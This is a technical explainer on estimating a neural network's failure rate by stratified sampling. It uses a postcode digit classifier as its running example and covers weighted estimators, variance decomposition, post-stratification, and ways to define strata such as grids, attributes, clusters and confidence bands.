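# Testing a neural network over a continuous input space by dividing it into strata

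## Why a continuous input space cannot be tested exhaustively

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another, and its parameters are set by training on examples. Because nobody wrote its rules by hand, engineers find out how well it works largely by running it on inputs and checking the outputs. Stratified testing is one way of choosing those inputs. Testers divide the range of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, run at least one test in each, and weight each region's results by how often inputs from that region occur in use. The method is meant for networks whose inputs vary continuously, such as images, sounds and sensor readings, and so cannot be covered by a finite list of cases.

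For example, a post office might use a small image classifier to sort letters by postcode. The classifier's input is a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale picture of a handwritten digit, and its output is one of the ten digits.

- The **input domain** is the set of all inputs the network may receive: here, every possible 28 × 28 picture.
- The **operational profile** is the probability distribution of the inputs it will meet in use: digits as the people of that district write them, with that office's scanner and its share of smudges.
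- The **oracle** is whatever decides whether an output is correct. For digits, a person looks at the picture.
- The **failure rate**, p, is the probability that the network handles a random input from the operational profile wrongly.
- A **partition** divides the input domain into regions that do not overlap and together cover all of it. Each region is a **stratum**. Sorting pictures into light, medium and dark by their average grey level gives a partition with three strata.

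The oracle, which determines whether an output is correct, is often the expensive part of a test. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) studies language models that classify program code. Each test pairs a piece of code with an expert's label, and any output that differs from the label is a failure. Automated oracles are rare in that setting, and checking a model's output about a security flaw may take a security analyst. The number of tests, n, is therefore limited even when computing time is cheap.

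### Counting the inputs

Each of the 784 pixels can take 256 grey levels, so the number of possible pictures is 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. A machine that tested a billion pictures a second would need more than 10¹⁸⁷¹ years.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same kind of argument about a much smaller device in his lecture *On the reliability of programs*. His university's computer multiplied 27-bit numbers, which gives 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, and he estimated that trying them all at 2¹⁴ a second would take 30,000 years. At a billion a second it would take about seven months, so faster hardware has made it feasible to test the multiplier exhaustively, but it does not noticeably shorten the same test for the picture.

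Nearly all of those pictures are grey noise that no scanner will ever produce, but excluding the noise still leaves too many to test. If each pixel in a single clean scan of a 7 can move by at most one grey level, there are at least 2⁷⁸⁴ possible pictures (about 10²³⁶, if every pixel starts at pure black or pure white) and as many as 3⁷⁸⁴ (about 10³⁷⁴, if none does), all of which would look the same to a person. And 256 grey levels is already a coarse rounding. If the input is a real number, such as a temperature or a distance, another possible value lies between any two, so no finite list can include them all.

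A natural alternative to testing every input is to lay a regular grid over the domain and run one test in each cell. With 10 divisions per input dimension, a grid over d dimensions requires 10^d tests.

| Input dimensions | Example | Cells in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | a point in a square | 10² = 100 |
| 5 | five sensor readings | 10⁵ = 100,000 |
| 784 | a 28 × 28 picture | 10⁷⁸⁴ |

A two-dimensional input space is easy to divide into a grid. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses as its running example a classifier for points in the unit square, from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility. For images, even cutting each dimension in half gives 10²³⁶ cells. Usable strata for images have to be far fewer, so each must be enormous. Even in the square, a hundred tests cover only a hundred points,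 and every cell still holds infinitely many untested inputs.

### The failure rate and the simplest way to estimate it

Write X for the input domain and OP(x) for the probability density of the operational profile. Let I(x) be the failure indicator, equal to 1 if the network fails on input x and 0 otherwise. Then

p = ∫ I(x) · OP(x) dx, taken over all x in X.

Dong and colleagues give this definition under the name "probability of misclassification per random input". For discrete inputs, such as pixels with 256 levels, a sum replaces the integral. Both add up the operational profile over the failing inputs. The result is the long-run fraction of independent inputs that fail.

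The number of failing inputs does not affect p. The classifier will output some digit for every noise picture, but those outputs do not raise p if the scanner never produces such pictures. The profile strongly affects p. Suppose the network fails on 1% of neatly written digits and 10% of hurried ones. At an office where 90% of the digits are neat, p is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. At an office where half are hurried, the same network has a failure rate of 5.5%. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) describes the goal of operational testing as estimating a network's expected accuracy, which is 1 − p, in a given operational context.

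Nobody can evaluate the integral directly, because that would require knowing I(x) everywhere. Simple random sampling estimates it instead. The tester draws n inputs independently from the operational profile, puts each to the oracle, and takes the fraction of failures, p̂, as the estimate. Over repeated samples p̂ averages out to p, so the estimate is unbiased. Its variance takes two steps to derive. A single result I is 0 or 1, so I² = I, and its variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides that by n:

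Var(p̂) = p(1 − p) / n.

In practice p is unknown, so the tester estimates the variance of the measured failure rate from the sample. *CPU Simulation Using Two-Phase Stratified Sampling* (2026), which applies the same theory to processor simulation, gives the general estimate as s²/n, where s² is the variance of the observed results. If the true failure rate is 2%, the standard error (the square root of the measured rate's variance) is about 0.44 percentage points with a thousand tests and 0.14 with ten thousand.

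This formula does not include the size of the input domain. A thousand random tests measure the failure rate of a network with 784 inputs as precisely as that of a network with two, provided p is the same. Random testing needs large samples when failures are rare. If p is 1 in 10,000, getting the standard error down to a tenth of p takes about a million labelled pictures, or some 1,400 hours of work at five seconds each. Dong and colleagues attribute the large samples to the extremely large population of possible images, but the formula does not support that reason for the average failure rate. *Operation is the hardest teacher* criticises samples that merely imitate expected use because, with a reliable network, nearly all the effort goes into tests that pass.

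A stratified method therefore has to achieve a variance below p(1 − p)/n with the same number of tests. In 2026, Asgari and colleagues still used simple random sampling as the baseline for twelve other strategies, which they tested on 17 fine-tuned models. The strategies' performance varied substantially across tasks and models, which is a reason not to assume an improvement.

### An average estimate and a guarantee for every input

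The claim that a set of tests "approximates exhaustive coverage" can mean two things. It can mean that p̂ is close to p, the value that testing every input with the right weights would have given. It can also mean that no input fails, so that I(x) = 0 for every x in X.

If a network is guaranteed never to fail on any input, its failure probability p is 0. The network can still fail when p = 0, because a single point in a continuous domain has probability zero under any density. In practice, testing can show only that p is probably below some small number, which leaves room for failures at many more points than one.

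Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) measured that gap in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Each input was a point in 500 dimensions on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network had to output which sphere the point was on. The oracle is perfect because the correct answer is known for every point. The operational profile is also known exactly, because the experimenters chose each sphere with equal probability and drew points uniformly from it. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million new random points.

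The network made no errors in 20 million independent tests, so we can say with 95% confidence that its average failure rate, p, is below about 1.5 in ten million. Few real systems will ever have such a good estimate of this average.

Gilmer and colleagues then searched for errors instead of sampling. They took a correctly classified point and moved it step by step in the direction that most increased the network's loss, returning it to its own sphere after each step so that the correct answer never changed. The search found misclassified points nearby. On the inner sphere, the mean distance from a random point to the nearest error the search could find was 0.18, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

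Errors can be that rare and that near because of how volume behaves in high dimensions. For this dataset, Gilmer and colleagues prove an upper limit, which holds for any model, on the average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error. The limit is roughly Φ⁻¹(1 − e)/√d, where e is the error rate on that sphere, d is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, the limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and still only about 0.23 for one error in ten million.

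It is uncertain how far this carries over to photographs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that real images are not spread uniformly over a sphere and may lie near a structured surface of much lower dimension. Gilmer and colleagues' search found no errors in their runs with fewer than 100 dimensions, though they note that this does not prove there were none. These doubts concern how close the errors lie, and an estimate of p still does not establish how the network behaves on every input.

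The same study could determine whether a simpler network on the same task was correct on every input by examining its coefficients. The network's decision boundary is an ellipsoid described by 500 coefficients, and it classifies every input correctly if and only if each coefficient lies between 1/1.3² and 1. All of them did after training on unlimited data, but most did not after training on a million examples, even though 20 million random tests again found no errors. Dijkstra argued that testing can show the presence of bugs in a program but never their absence, so proving their absence requires examining how the program works. For neural networks, this means proofs that hold over whole regions of inputs.

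The claim a user needs depends on the use. Dong and colleagues favor the average because every practical application has some acceptable level of risk and perfect robustness is very rarely achievable. This seems right for sorting letters, since a misrouted letter arrives a day late. The argument is weaker where someone may deliberately search for failing inputs, because that person does not draw inputs from the operational profile.

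### Two origins

Software engineers and survey statisticians both developed the idea of dividing inputs into regions, but for different purposes.

Software testers wanted to cover every input with few tests. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) describe dividing a program's input domain into classes whose points are in some sense the same, then trying one representative of each. They connect this approach with earlier work by Goodenough and Gerhart, Weyuker and Ostrand, and Richardson and Clarke. Testers still learn it as equivalence partitioning. *Test Analysis and Design*, training material from the American certification board ASTQB, bases it on the expectation that the program will process all elements of a partition in the same way. To test a program that accepts the number of a month, a tester tries one number from 1 to 12, one below 1 and one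 above 12.

A single test shows how a program behaves on a whole class of inputs only if the class is homogeneous, meaning that the program succeeds on all of its members or fails on all of them. Hamlet and Taylor object that practical classes usually mix successes and failures, and that anyone who could establish homogeneous classes would already have a proof of correctness and would not need the tests.

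Survey statisticians wanted to estimate an average over a population. According to the Statistics Canada history *Sample survey theory and methods*, Arthur Bowley dated the first use of a sample to draw inferences about a population to his own 1912 study of Reading, and Jerzy Neyman laid the foundations of probability sampling in 1934. Neyman's *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934) compares "unrestricted" sampling, which draws individuals at random from the whole population, with stratified sampling, which first divides the population into strata and then draws at random from each. Bowley had considered only samples proportional to the size of each stratum, but Neyman allowed samples of any size. Neyman also noted that an attribute a person either has or lacks can be given the value 1 or 0, so that its average is a proportion. If the population consists of inputs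 instead of people and the attribute is failure, that proportion is p.

Strata in a survey need not be homogeneous, because sampling at random within each one accounts for the mixture, but the sampling must be random. Neyman's paper was largely a criticism of purposive selection, the practice of picking groups so that the sample matches known averages. The statisticians Gini and Galvani had used it to choose 29 of Italy's 214 districts to represent the whole country. Neyman replied that standard errors have no meaning when no part of the selection is random. Similarly, if a tester picks the most typical-looking picture from each stratum by hand, the tests may expose a fault, but the variance formulas do not apply to them.

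## How test results become a weighted estimate

A stratified test run gives a separate failure share for each stratum, such as one for clear pictures and another for smudged ones. The tester wants a single number, the failure rate p over the whole domain. The definition of p as an integral determines how to combine the shares.

### From an integral to a weighted sum

Suppose a partition has H strata, X₁ to X_H. Because the strata cover the whole domain and do not overlap, the integral that defines p is the sum of H smaller integrals:

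p = Σ ∫ I(x) · OP(x) dx, with the h-th integral taken over X_h.

The **stratum weight**, W_h, is the probability that an input from the operational profile falls in stratum h. It equals the integral of OP(x) over X_h, and the weights sum to 1. Inputs within the stratum follow the density OP(x)/W_h, which is the operational profile rescaled to integrate to 1 over X_h alone. The stratum's own failure rate is therefore

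p_h = ∫ I(x) · OP(x)/W_h dx, taken over X_h.

Multiplying p_h by W_h gives back the h-th integral, so

p = Σ W_h p_h.

The weighted sum is exact for strata of any shape, even if a stratum mixes inputs that pass with inputs that fail. But the strata must form a partition, because the sum would count failures twice where strata overlapped and miss failures in any gap between them.

To estimate p_h, the tester draws n_h inputs at random from stratum h, puts each to the oracle and takes the fraction that fail, p̂_h. Replacing each p_h with its p̂_h gives the stratified estimator:

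p̂_st = Σ W_h p̂_h.

Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, use this formula to estimate a classifier's accuracy. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, apply it to neural networks. Accuracy is 1 − p, so its estimate has the same variance as the estimate of p. The method is also a standard way to compute integrals. Mascagni, in *General Principles of Monte Carlo*, describes breaking the range of integration into pieces and sampling each separately.

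The estimator is unbiased. An input drawn at random from stratum h fails with probability p_h, so the expected value of its result is p_h, and so is the expected value of the average of n_h such results. Then

E[p̂_st] = Σ W_h E[p̂_h] = Σ W_h p_h = p.

The proof holds for any n_h of at least 1, as long as the tester fixes the sample sizes without looking at the results. It also assumes the weights are known, and an error in them shifts the estimate.

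"At random" here means according to the operational profile within the stratum. If a stratum is a box in the input space, a tester can easily fill it with uniformly distributed random points, but the share of failures among them estimates p_h only if real inputs are also distributed uniformly within the box. It is safer to draw inputs from the operational profile and keep each one only if its stratum has not yet reached its quota, continuing until every quota is full. Filling a quota of 20 in a stratum with weight 0.02 takes about 1,000 draws. This is usually practical because only the inputs the tester keeps go to the oracle.

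*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) writes the estimator in another form, called the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. It applies to a finite pool of N recorded inputs and divides each result by the probability that the sampling plan selects that input. If stratum h holds N_h of the inputs, that probability is n_h/N_h, so each failure there adds (1/N) · (N_h/n_h) to the estimate. This equals W_h/n_h, the same amount as before. Dividing by the selection probability makes a failure count for less when the tester has deliberately oversampled inputs of its kind.

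### What stratifying removes from the variance

The formula for simple random sampling applies within each stratum, so the variance of p̂_h is p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h. Multiplying an estimate by W_h multiplies its variance by W_h². The tester draws from each stratum independently, so the variances add:

Var(p̂_st) = Σ W_h² p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h.

Under **proportional allocation**, each stratum gets tests in proportion to its weight, so n_h = W_h n. One factor of W_h cancels, leaving

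Var(p̂_prop) = (1/n) Σ W_h p_h(1 − p_h).

The variance under simple random sampling is p(1 − p)/n. To compare the two, split p(1 − p) as follows:

p(1 − p) = Σ W_h p_h(1 − p_h) + Σ W_h (p_h − p)².

The first sum is the average within-stratum variance. The second is the between-stratum variance, which measures how far the strata's failure rates lie from the overall rate. The weighted average of the p_h is p, so the first sum equals p − Σ W_h p_h² and the second equals Σ W_h p_h² − p². They add up to p − p², which confirms the identity.

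Proportional allocation thus removes the between-stratum variance but not the within-stratum variance. In a simple random sample, the number of tests that land in a stratum with a high failure rate varies by chance. The sample overstates p if it has too many of these tests and understates p if it has too few. Proportional allocation prevents this by fixing the number of tests in each stratum in advance, but the inputs within each stratum are still chosen at random.

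Proportional allocation therefore never has a larger variance than simple random sampling, and the two variances are equal if all strata have the same failure rate. Kumar and Raj derive the same difference, but note that stratifying a finite pool can do slightly worse if the strata contain very few inputs each and have nearly equal failure rates. This exception does not arise in a continuous domain, because its strata contain infinitely many inputs.

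When tests are drawn without replacement from a finite pool, Fogliato and colleagues multiply the variances by 1 − n/N, which is 0.99 for 1,000 tests from a pool of 100,000. The smaller variance describes the error in estimating the pool's failure rate, which differs a little from p because the pool is itself a sample from the operational profile.

### A worked example with four strata

Suppose the post office sorts its pictures of digits into four strata: clear, faint, smudged, and partly covered by a postmark. The weights and failure rates below are invented. A real tester would know the weights, at least roughly, but not the failure rates.

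| Stratum | Weight W_h | Failure rate p_h | Share of p: W_h p_h | Within: W_h p_h(1 − p_h) | Between: W_h(p_h − p)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.00070 | 0.00010 |
| Faint | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.0020 | 0.00198 | 0.00000 |
| Smudged | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.0040 | 0.00380 | 0.00011 |
| Postmarked | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.0060 | 0.00420 | 0.00165 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0127 | 0.01068 | 0.00186 |

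The true failure rate is 0.0127, or 1.27%. Postmarked pictures make up 2% of the mail and almost half of the failures.

With 1,000 tests, the variance under simple random sampling is (0.01068 + 0.00186)/1,000, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.00354. Proportional allocation assigns 700, 200, 80 and 20 tests to the four strata. This removes the variance between strata, 0.00186, and lowers the standard error to 0.00327.

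If the run finds 1, 2, 4 and 6 failures, the estimate is

0.70 × 1/700 + 0.20 × 2/200 + 0.08 × 4/80 + 0.02 × 6/20 = 0.013.

The weighted estimate equals the raw failure rate of 13 in 1,000 tests. As *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) points out, the stratified estimate under proportional allocation is a plain average, because each stratum's sample size is already proportional to its weight.

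Stratification improves the estimate modestly. The ratio of the stratified variance to the simple random one, which the lecture notes *Stratified Samples* (2012) call the "design effect", is 0.85 here. Simple random sampling would need about 1,174 tests to match the precision of the 1,000 stratified tests. Even with strata, the standard error is a quarter of the failure rate.

The reason is that most failures occur in strata where most inputs pass. Some algebra on the identity above makes this precise. Pick a failing input at random and look at the failure rate of its stratum. Call the average of that rate over all failures m. The fraction of the variance that proportional allocation removes is then

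(m − p)/(1 − p).

In the example, m is about 0.16 and the fraction is 15%. Cutting the variance tenfold would require m to be at least 0.9, which means a typical failure would come from a stratum where nine inputs in ten fail. This is hard to achieve with a reliable network unless the tester can predict which inputs it will get wrong.

Kumar and Raj measured the gain for real classifiers on three large datasets, which they divided into strata by the classifier's score. To estimate accuracy with an average error of one percentage point on a collection of news texts, they needed 218 labels with proportional allocation instead of 284, or 23% fewer. The reductions on the other two datasets were about 12.5% and 16%.

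Fogliato and colleagues estimated the accuracy of CLIP, a network that classifies images by matching them with text descriptions, on a large set of tasks. They grouped images into ten strata using predictions of whether CLIP would be right on each one. Stratified sampling reduced the number of labels needed to about a tenth on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, but did not reduce the number on Dmlab Frames, a set of scenes from a simulated environment. The predictions for Dmlab Frames were similar whether CLIP was right or wrong, so the strata had similar failure rates and there was little between-stratum variance to remove.

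Guerriero and colleagues found a smaller difference between stratified and simple random sampling. They compared the two, along with six other techniques, on 11 networks with 200 tests per run. Their stratified version favoured strata whose predictions varied most, as in Neyman allocation, instead of allocating tests in proportion to stratum size. The two methods mostly estimated accuracy about equally well. This is weak evidence against a small gain from stratifying, because they repeated each run only 30 times. A typical error measured from 30 repetitions is itself uncertain by about 13%, which is more than the 8% reduction in standard error in the post office example.

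A stratification that works on familiar data may also stop helping on operational data. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* reports that strata based on the classifier's confidence lost most of their advantage when the model fitted the operational data poorly, which is the situation operational testing is meant to detect. Even then, under proportional allocation, the estimate stays unbiased and its variance is no higher than a simple random sample's.

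### What breaks the estimate

The proof that p̂_st is unbiased assumes a random draw in every stratum. Suppose the tester instead picks the 80 most typical smudged pictures, and the network fails only on the badly smudged ones. All 80 pass, and the estimate omits the 0.0040 that this stratum should contribute. Testing 800 typical pictures would leave the same error, because a larger sample reduces only random error. The tester could not detect this error from the results.

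Testing each stratum at its centre would be harmless with enough strata. As the strata shrink, a smaller share of them contain both passing and failing inputs, so the result at the centre becomes a good guide to the rest of the stratum. This is feasible in the unit square, but 784-pixel images would need too many strata.

An estimate from a hand-picked sample may be accurate, but Neyman pointed out that this depends on hypotheses about the population that only an extensive inquiry could check. Gini and Galvani's sample of Italian districts matched the national averages of the seven characteristics used to select it. It often matched the averages of other characteristics poorly, and it matched the distribution of values around the averages even less well.

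Guerriero and colleagues point out that PACE and DeepReduce, two methods of selecting test inputs for neural networks, similarly don't guarantee an unbiased estimate. PACE groups the inputs into clusters and selects representatives of each, and DeepReduce looks for a small subset that activates the network's neurons much as the full set does. Both may still be useful for cutting down a test suite.

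Leaving out the weights causes a different error. The unweighted mean of the four failure rates is 0.090, seven times the true rate. It would be right for an office where a quarter of all pictures carried a postmark, but no real office has that many. The unweighted mean also depends on how finely the tester divides the domain. Splitting the clear pictures into seven equal strata, each with a failure rate of 0.001, would lower it to 0.037 but leave the weighted sum at 0.0127, even though neither the network nor the mail had changed.

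The same thing happens when a tester runs 250 tests in every stratum and reports the overall pass rate. On average, 9% of those tests would fail. In the weighted estimate, a failure among the clear pictures counts 35 times as much as one among the postmarked pictures, because clear pictures are 35 times as common in the mail.

A single random test per stratum keeps the estimate unbiased, since the proof allows n_h = 1. With only the four strata above, the estimate would be 0 about two times in three, and its average over many repetitions would still be 0.0127. The trouble is measuring the variance. Kumar and Raj give the usual unbiased estimate of it:

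Σ W_h² p̂_h(1 − p̂_h) / (n_h − 1).

With one test in a stratum, p̂_h is either 0 or 1, so the numerator and denominator are both zero. Putting n_h in the denominator does not help, because the estimated variance is then exactly zero, which would imply that four tests leave no uncertainty.

A tester can only get further by assuming something about the strata. Kumar and Raj note that if every stratum is homogeneous in Hamlet and Taylor's sense, one label per stratum gives the exact accuracy, because every p_h(1 − p_h) is zero and so is the variance. One result per stratum cannot confirm that the strata are homogeneous. With a second test in each stratum, the tester can in principle estimate the variance, and the usual remedies for single-test strata involve merging neighbouring strata to get a second test.

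The problem is milder with larger samples. With 700 tests in the stratum of clear pictures and a failure rate of 0.001, about half of all runs produce no failures in that stratum. In those runs, the stratum adds nothing to the estimated variance, although it does contribute to the true variance.

### Weighting results that already exist

Testers often run their tests before defining strata. If the tests form a simple random sample from the operational profile, the tester can still use **post-stratification**, which means sorting the tests into strata afterwards, computing p̂_h for each stratum, and combining these estimates with the known weights.

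Suppose a simple random sample of 1,000 pictures happens to contain 698 clear, 198 faint, 78 smudged and 26 postmarked ones, with 1, 2, 4 and 8 failures. The plain failure share is 15/1,000, or 0.0150. But postmarked pictures are 2.6% of this sample and only 2% of the mail. The post-stratified estimate is

0.70 × 1/698 + 0.20 × 2/198 + 0.08 × 4/78 + 0.02 × 8/26 = 0.0133.

The correction works because the tests that landed in a stratum are random draws from within it, however many there are. So, given the counts, the estimate is unbiased as long as every stratum has at least one test, and the variance formula for p̂_st applies with the observed n_h.

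The price is that the counts are no longer under the tester's control. Averaged over possible samples, the variance is approximately

(1/n) Σ W_h p_h(1 − p_h) + (1/n²) Σ (1 − W_h) p_h(1 − p_h).

The first term is the variance under proportional allocation. The second is the variance added because the counts vary, and it shrinks quickly as n grows because n is squared. In the example, the standard error is 0.00331, against 0.00327 for proportional allocation and 0.00354 for the plain average, so post-stratification keeps most of the gain from proportional allocation at this sample size. With 100 tests it is much less dependable, because there is a 13% chance that the sample contains no postmarked picture, leaving no p̂_h for that stratum in the sum.

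The weights must also come from a source other than the tested sample. If the tester sets W_h to the observed share n_h/n, the counts cancel and the estimate reduces to the plain failure share. A large collection of unlabelled scans could supply the weights, because sorting scans into strata doesn't require knowing which digits they show.

Choosing strata after looking at the failures can invalidate the estimate even when every weight is correct. A tester could draw a stratum tightly around the 15 failing pictures. All the tests inside it would fail and all the others would pass, so the estimate would equal the stratum's weight, which the tester could make as close to zero as they like. The strata should follow from a rule that someone could have written down before seeing the results.

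Post-stratification can also estimate the failure rate under a different operational profile. At an office with weights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10, the same four failure rates give an overall rate of 0.0385, about three times the first office's rate. This estimate assumes that smudged pictures at one office are like those at the other, and likewise for the other strata. The first office's estimate did not require that assumption. Reweighting cannot fix a hand-picked sample, because it corrects the balance between strata but leaves any bias within them.

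Fogliato and colleagues recommend a related method, the difference estimator, for a random sample that already exists. It needs a prediction q(x) of the probability that the network fails on each input x in a large unlabelled pool. The tester averages q(x) over the pool and adds the mean of I(x) − q(x) over the labelled sample as a correction. If the predictions are too low, the correction raises the estimate by the right amount on average, so the estimate is unbiased as long as the predictions do not depend on those labels. Setting q(x) to the observed failure share of the input's stratum makes the correction zero and gives the post-stratified estimate.

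The variance now depends on how much I(x) − q(x) varies, so bad predictions can increase it. In the CLIP experiments, uncalibrated predictions (ones whose stated probabilities need not match actual frequencies) sometimes gave a substantially larger error than the plain average. Calibrated predictions always did at least as well as the plain average, and about as well as proportional allocation. But Fogliato and colleagues calibrated them using the labels from a random half of each dataset. A tester who can get only a few hundred labels would have to calibrate on far fewer, or reuse labels from an earlier test.

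## Ways of drawing the regions

The weighted estimate is unbiased for strata of any shape, so testers can draw them however they like. Some ways of drawing them make the estimate much more precise than a random sample would, some make no difference, and some are impossible to carry out. A usable partition has to meet four conditions:

- Every input belongs to exactly one stratum, including inputs that nobody thought of.
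- The tester can work out an input's stratum without the oracle, and cheaply enough to do so for thousands of inputs.
- The tester can estimate each stratum's weight, usually by sorting a large unlabelled collection and counting.
- Inputs within a stratum behave alike, so that failures concentrate in some strata and are rare in others.

If inputs within a stratum do not behave alike, stratifying gains little or nothing. The other three conditions are necessary for a valid estimate.

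Testers can't know before testing whether inputs behave alike. Cheng and Yan (2021), in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, therefore speak of "believed equivalence". Experts group inputs that they expect to produce the same outcome, and keep the group as long as every test in it gives the same result. For a network that detects vehicles ahead, they might group all images of straight roads in sunny weather. If the network then misses a white vehicle on a sunny, snow-covered road, the engineers can repair the network or split the group, for example by adding snow as a category.

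Cheng and Yan prove that a tester can always restore agreement by adding a category with one value for all the earlier tests and another for the counterexample. This works because agreement concerns only the tests already run, so it is no evidence about untested inputs in either group. A tester who splits a stratum because of a failure needs fresh random tests in both parts, since reusing the old results would amount to drawing a boundary around the failures.

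### A grid on the raw inputs

The simplest way to draw the regions is to use the input's own numbers. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, give an example with three numbers, each at least 0 and less than 3. Rounding each number down gives 3³ = 27 cells, and the input (2.4, 0.7, 2.9) goes to cell (2, 0, 2). If a number has no upper limit, the outermost cells can extend to infinity so that every value has a cell.

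A grid suits a network with a few inputs that each have a physical meaning, such as speed and distance. It fails for pictures, partly because there are too many cells and partly because nearly identical pictures fall in different cells. Suppose the post office classes each of the 784 pixels in a scan as light or dark. Moving a handwritten 7 one pixel to the right leaves it a 7, but pixels along the edges of every stroke change class, so the picture lands in a different cell. A set of 100,000 scans would probably occupy almost 100,000 cells. The tester could not estimate the cells' weights, and would have no reason to think that neighbouring cells differ in failure rate.

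### Named attributes of the operating conditions

Testers can instead describe an input by a few attributes that people have names for, such as weather, road type and lighting. Each attribute takes exactly one of a short list of values, and each combination of values, such as "rain, motorway, night", is a stratum.

Some combinations cannot occur, such as snow on the road surface inside a long tunnel. Cheng and colleagues let experts write rules that exclude them. In the 27-cell example, one rule leaves 21 possible cells. Excluding impossible strata helps with estimation because they have weight zero and can never receive a test. Even with such rules, each added attribute multiplies the number of combinations.

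Cheng and colleagues also attach weights to attribute values. These weights reflect importance and set how many data points a combination should have, so they are different from the stratum weights W_h. A regulator may reasonably want many tests of pedestrians half hidden by parked cars, but W_h for that stratum must still be the probability of meeting one.

A new input gets its attributes from a record made at the time (a clock, a map, a weather service), from a person, or from a second network that recognises weather or lighting. The second network will make mistakes, but strata such as "images the weather network classifies as rainy" still form a valid partition, though perhaps a less homogeneous one. The estimate goes wrong if people sort the tests while the network sorts the collection that supplies the weights, because the weights and the failure rates then belong to different strata.

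Some natural attributes take too much work to determine. One of Cheng and Yan's example categories is whether there really is a vehicle ahead, and finding that out for a recorded road image takes as much work as running the oracle. Strata based on the true digit would have the same problem at the post office.

With a simulator, the tester sets the attributes before producing the image, so they don't have to be labelled afterwards. Cheng and colleagues built a prototype that combines traffic simulators with image synthesis to produce scenarios for a front-car detector. But simulated images don't follow the same distribution as images from the road. The failure rate measured within "rain, motorway, night" is therefore the rate for simulated images, even if the regions are weighted correctly.

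When regions are defined by named attributes, an engineer can act on the result. If the failure rate is high on wet roads at night, the team knows what data to collect next. But people choose the attributes, so they may omit something that makes the network fail, like the snow in Cheng and Yan's example, and the conditions they consider difficult may make no difference to the network.

### Clusters in a learned representation

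Many networks turn an input into a shorter list of numbers, called a representation, and inputs with similar content tend to have representations that are close together. A tester can compute representations for a large collection of unlabelled inputs, then run a clustering algorithm such as k-means on them to find a chosen number of centres. Each centre defines a stratum, and a new input belongs to the stratum whose centre is nearest to its representation. Every input belongs to exactly one stratum, provided the tester has a rule for ties and fixes the representation and the centres before testing starts.

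Some clustering methods don't give a fixed partition. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes TensorFuzz, a testing tool that starts a new cluster when a layer's outputs are farther than a set distance from the existing clusters. Because the set of clusters isn't final until testing stops, testers can't assign weights to the clusters in advance.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, clustered the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10 and found that 40 clusters suited the data best. They measured a set's diversity by how many clusters it reaches, and found that 40 pictures, one from each cluster, represented the diversity of the full set. Any such set reaches all 40 clusters by construction, so the result does not show whether 40 tests are enough to estimate a failure rate.

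In another experiment, Kim and colleagues grouped the same pictures into 100 clusters by how strongly they activated the network's neurons. They took the picture nearest each centre and made noisy copies of these 100 until the new set was as large as the original. They then measured the distance between the new set's average activation pattern and that of the full test set, where 0 means identical. The distance was 0.00008, clearly better than the 0.011 for 100 pictures from a single cluster. Choosing 100 pictures at random did about as well, with an average of 0.00006, so a random sample of that size is spread widely enough across the clusters.

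Nearest-centre assignment puts every input in a cluster, even an input that resembles none of them. A photograph of a cat fed to the digit classifier would go into the closest cluster of digits. A tester can set a maximum distance and put everything beyond it in a separate stratum. The representation may also ignore the differences that cause failures. Kim and colleagues point out that two pictures can look almost the same to a person and produce very different neuron outputs, so the choice of representation determines which inputs count as similar. If the representation comes from the network under test, retraining that network changes the strata, and testers can no longer compare failure rates stratum by stratum between versions. Some methods for image classifiers divide the representation into regular cells instead of clusters.

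### Bands of the model's own confidence

A classifier usually gives each possible answer a probability, and its confidence is the probability of the answer it chooses. Confidence takes almost no work to compute, and a network should be wrong more often when its confidence is low. The tester divides the range of confidence into bands, and a new input goes into the band that contains the network's confidence on it.

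In *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, Li and colleagues ranked all the unlabelled inputs by confidence and divided them into three strata: the top 80%, the next 10% and the bottom 10%. The weights are therefore 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. They expected the less confident strata to vary more, so they gave 40% of the tests to each of the two lower strata and 20% to the top one. They chose these settings after pilot experiments.

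The experiments used the MNIST handwritten digits, with samples of 35 to 180 labelled pictures and 50 repetitions at each sample size. Three networks were trained on correct labels, and three on data in which every 8 was labelled 0 and every 0 was labelled 8. All six then classified the original test pictures.

| Training labels | Accuracy | Variance relative to simple random sampling |
|---|---|---|
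| Correct (LeNet-1) | 93.1% | 0.379 |
| Correct (LeNet-4) | 96.8% | 0.372 |
| Correct (LeNet-5) | 98.7% | 0.198 |
| 8 and 0 exchanged | 79.5% | 3.263 |
| 7 and 1 exchanged | 77.3% | 3.836 |
| 9 and 3 exchanged | 79.1% | 2.919 |

At a relative variance of 0.198 the tester needs about a fifth as many labels, and at 3.263 more than three times as many.

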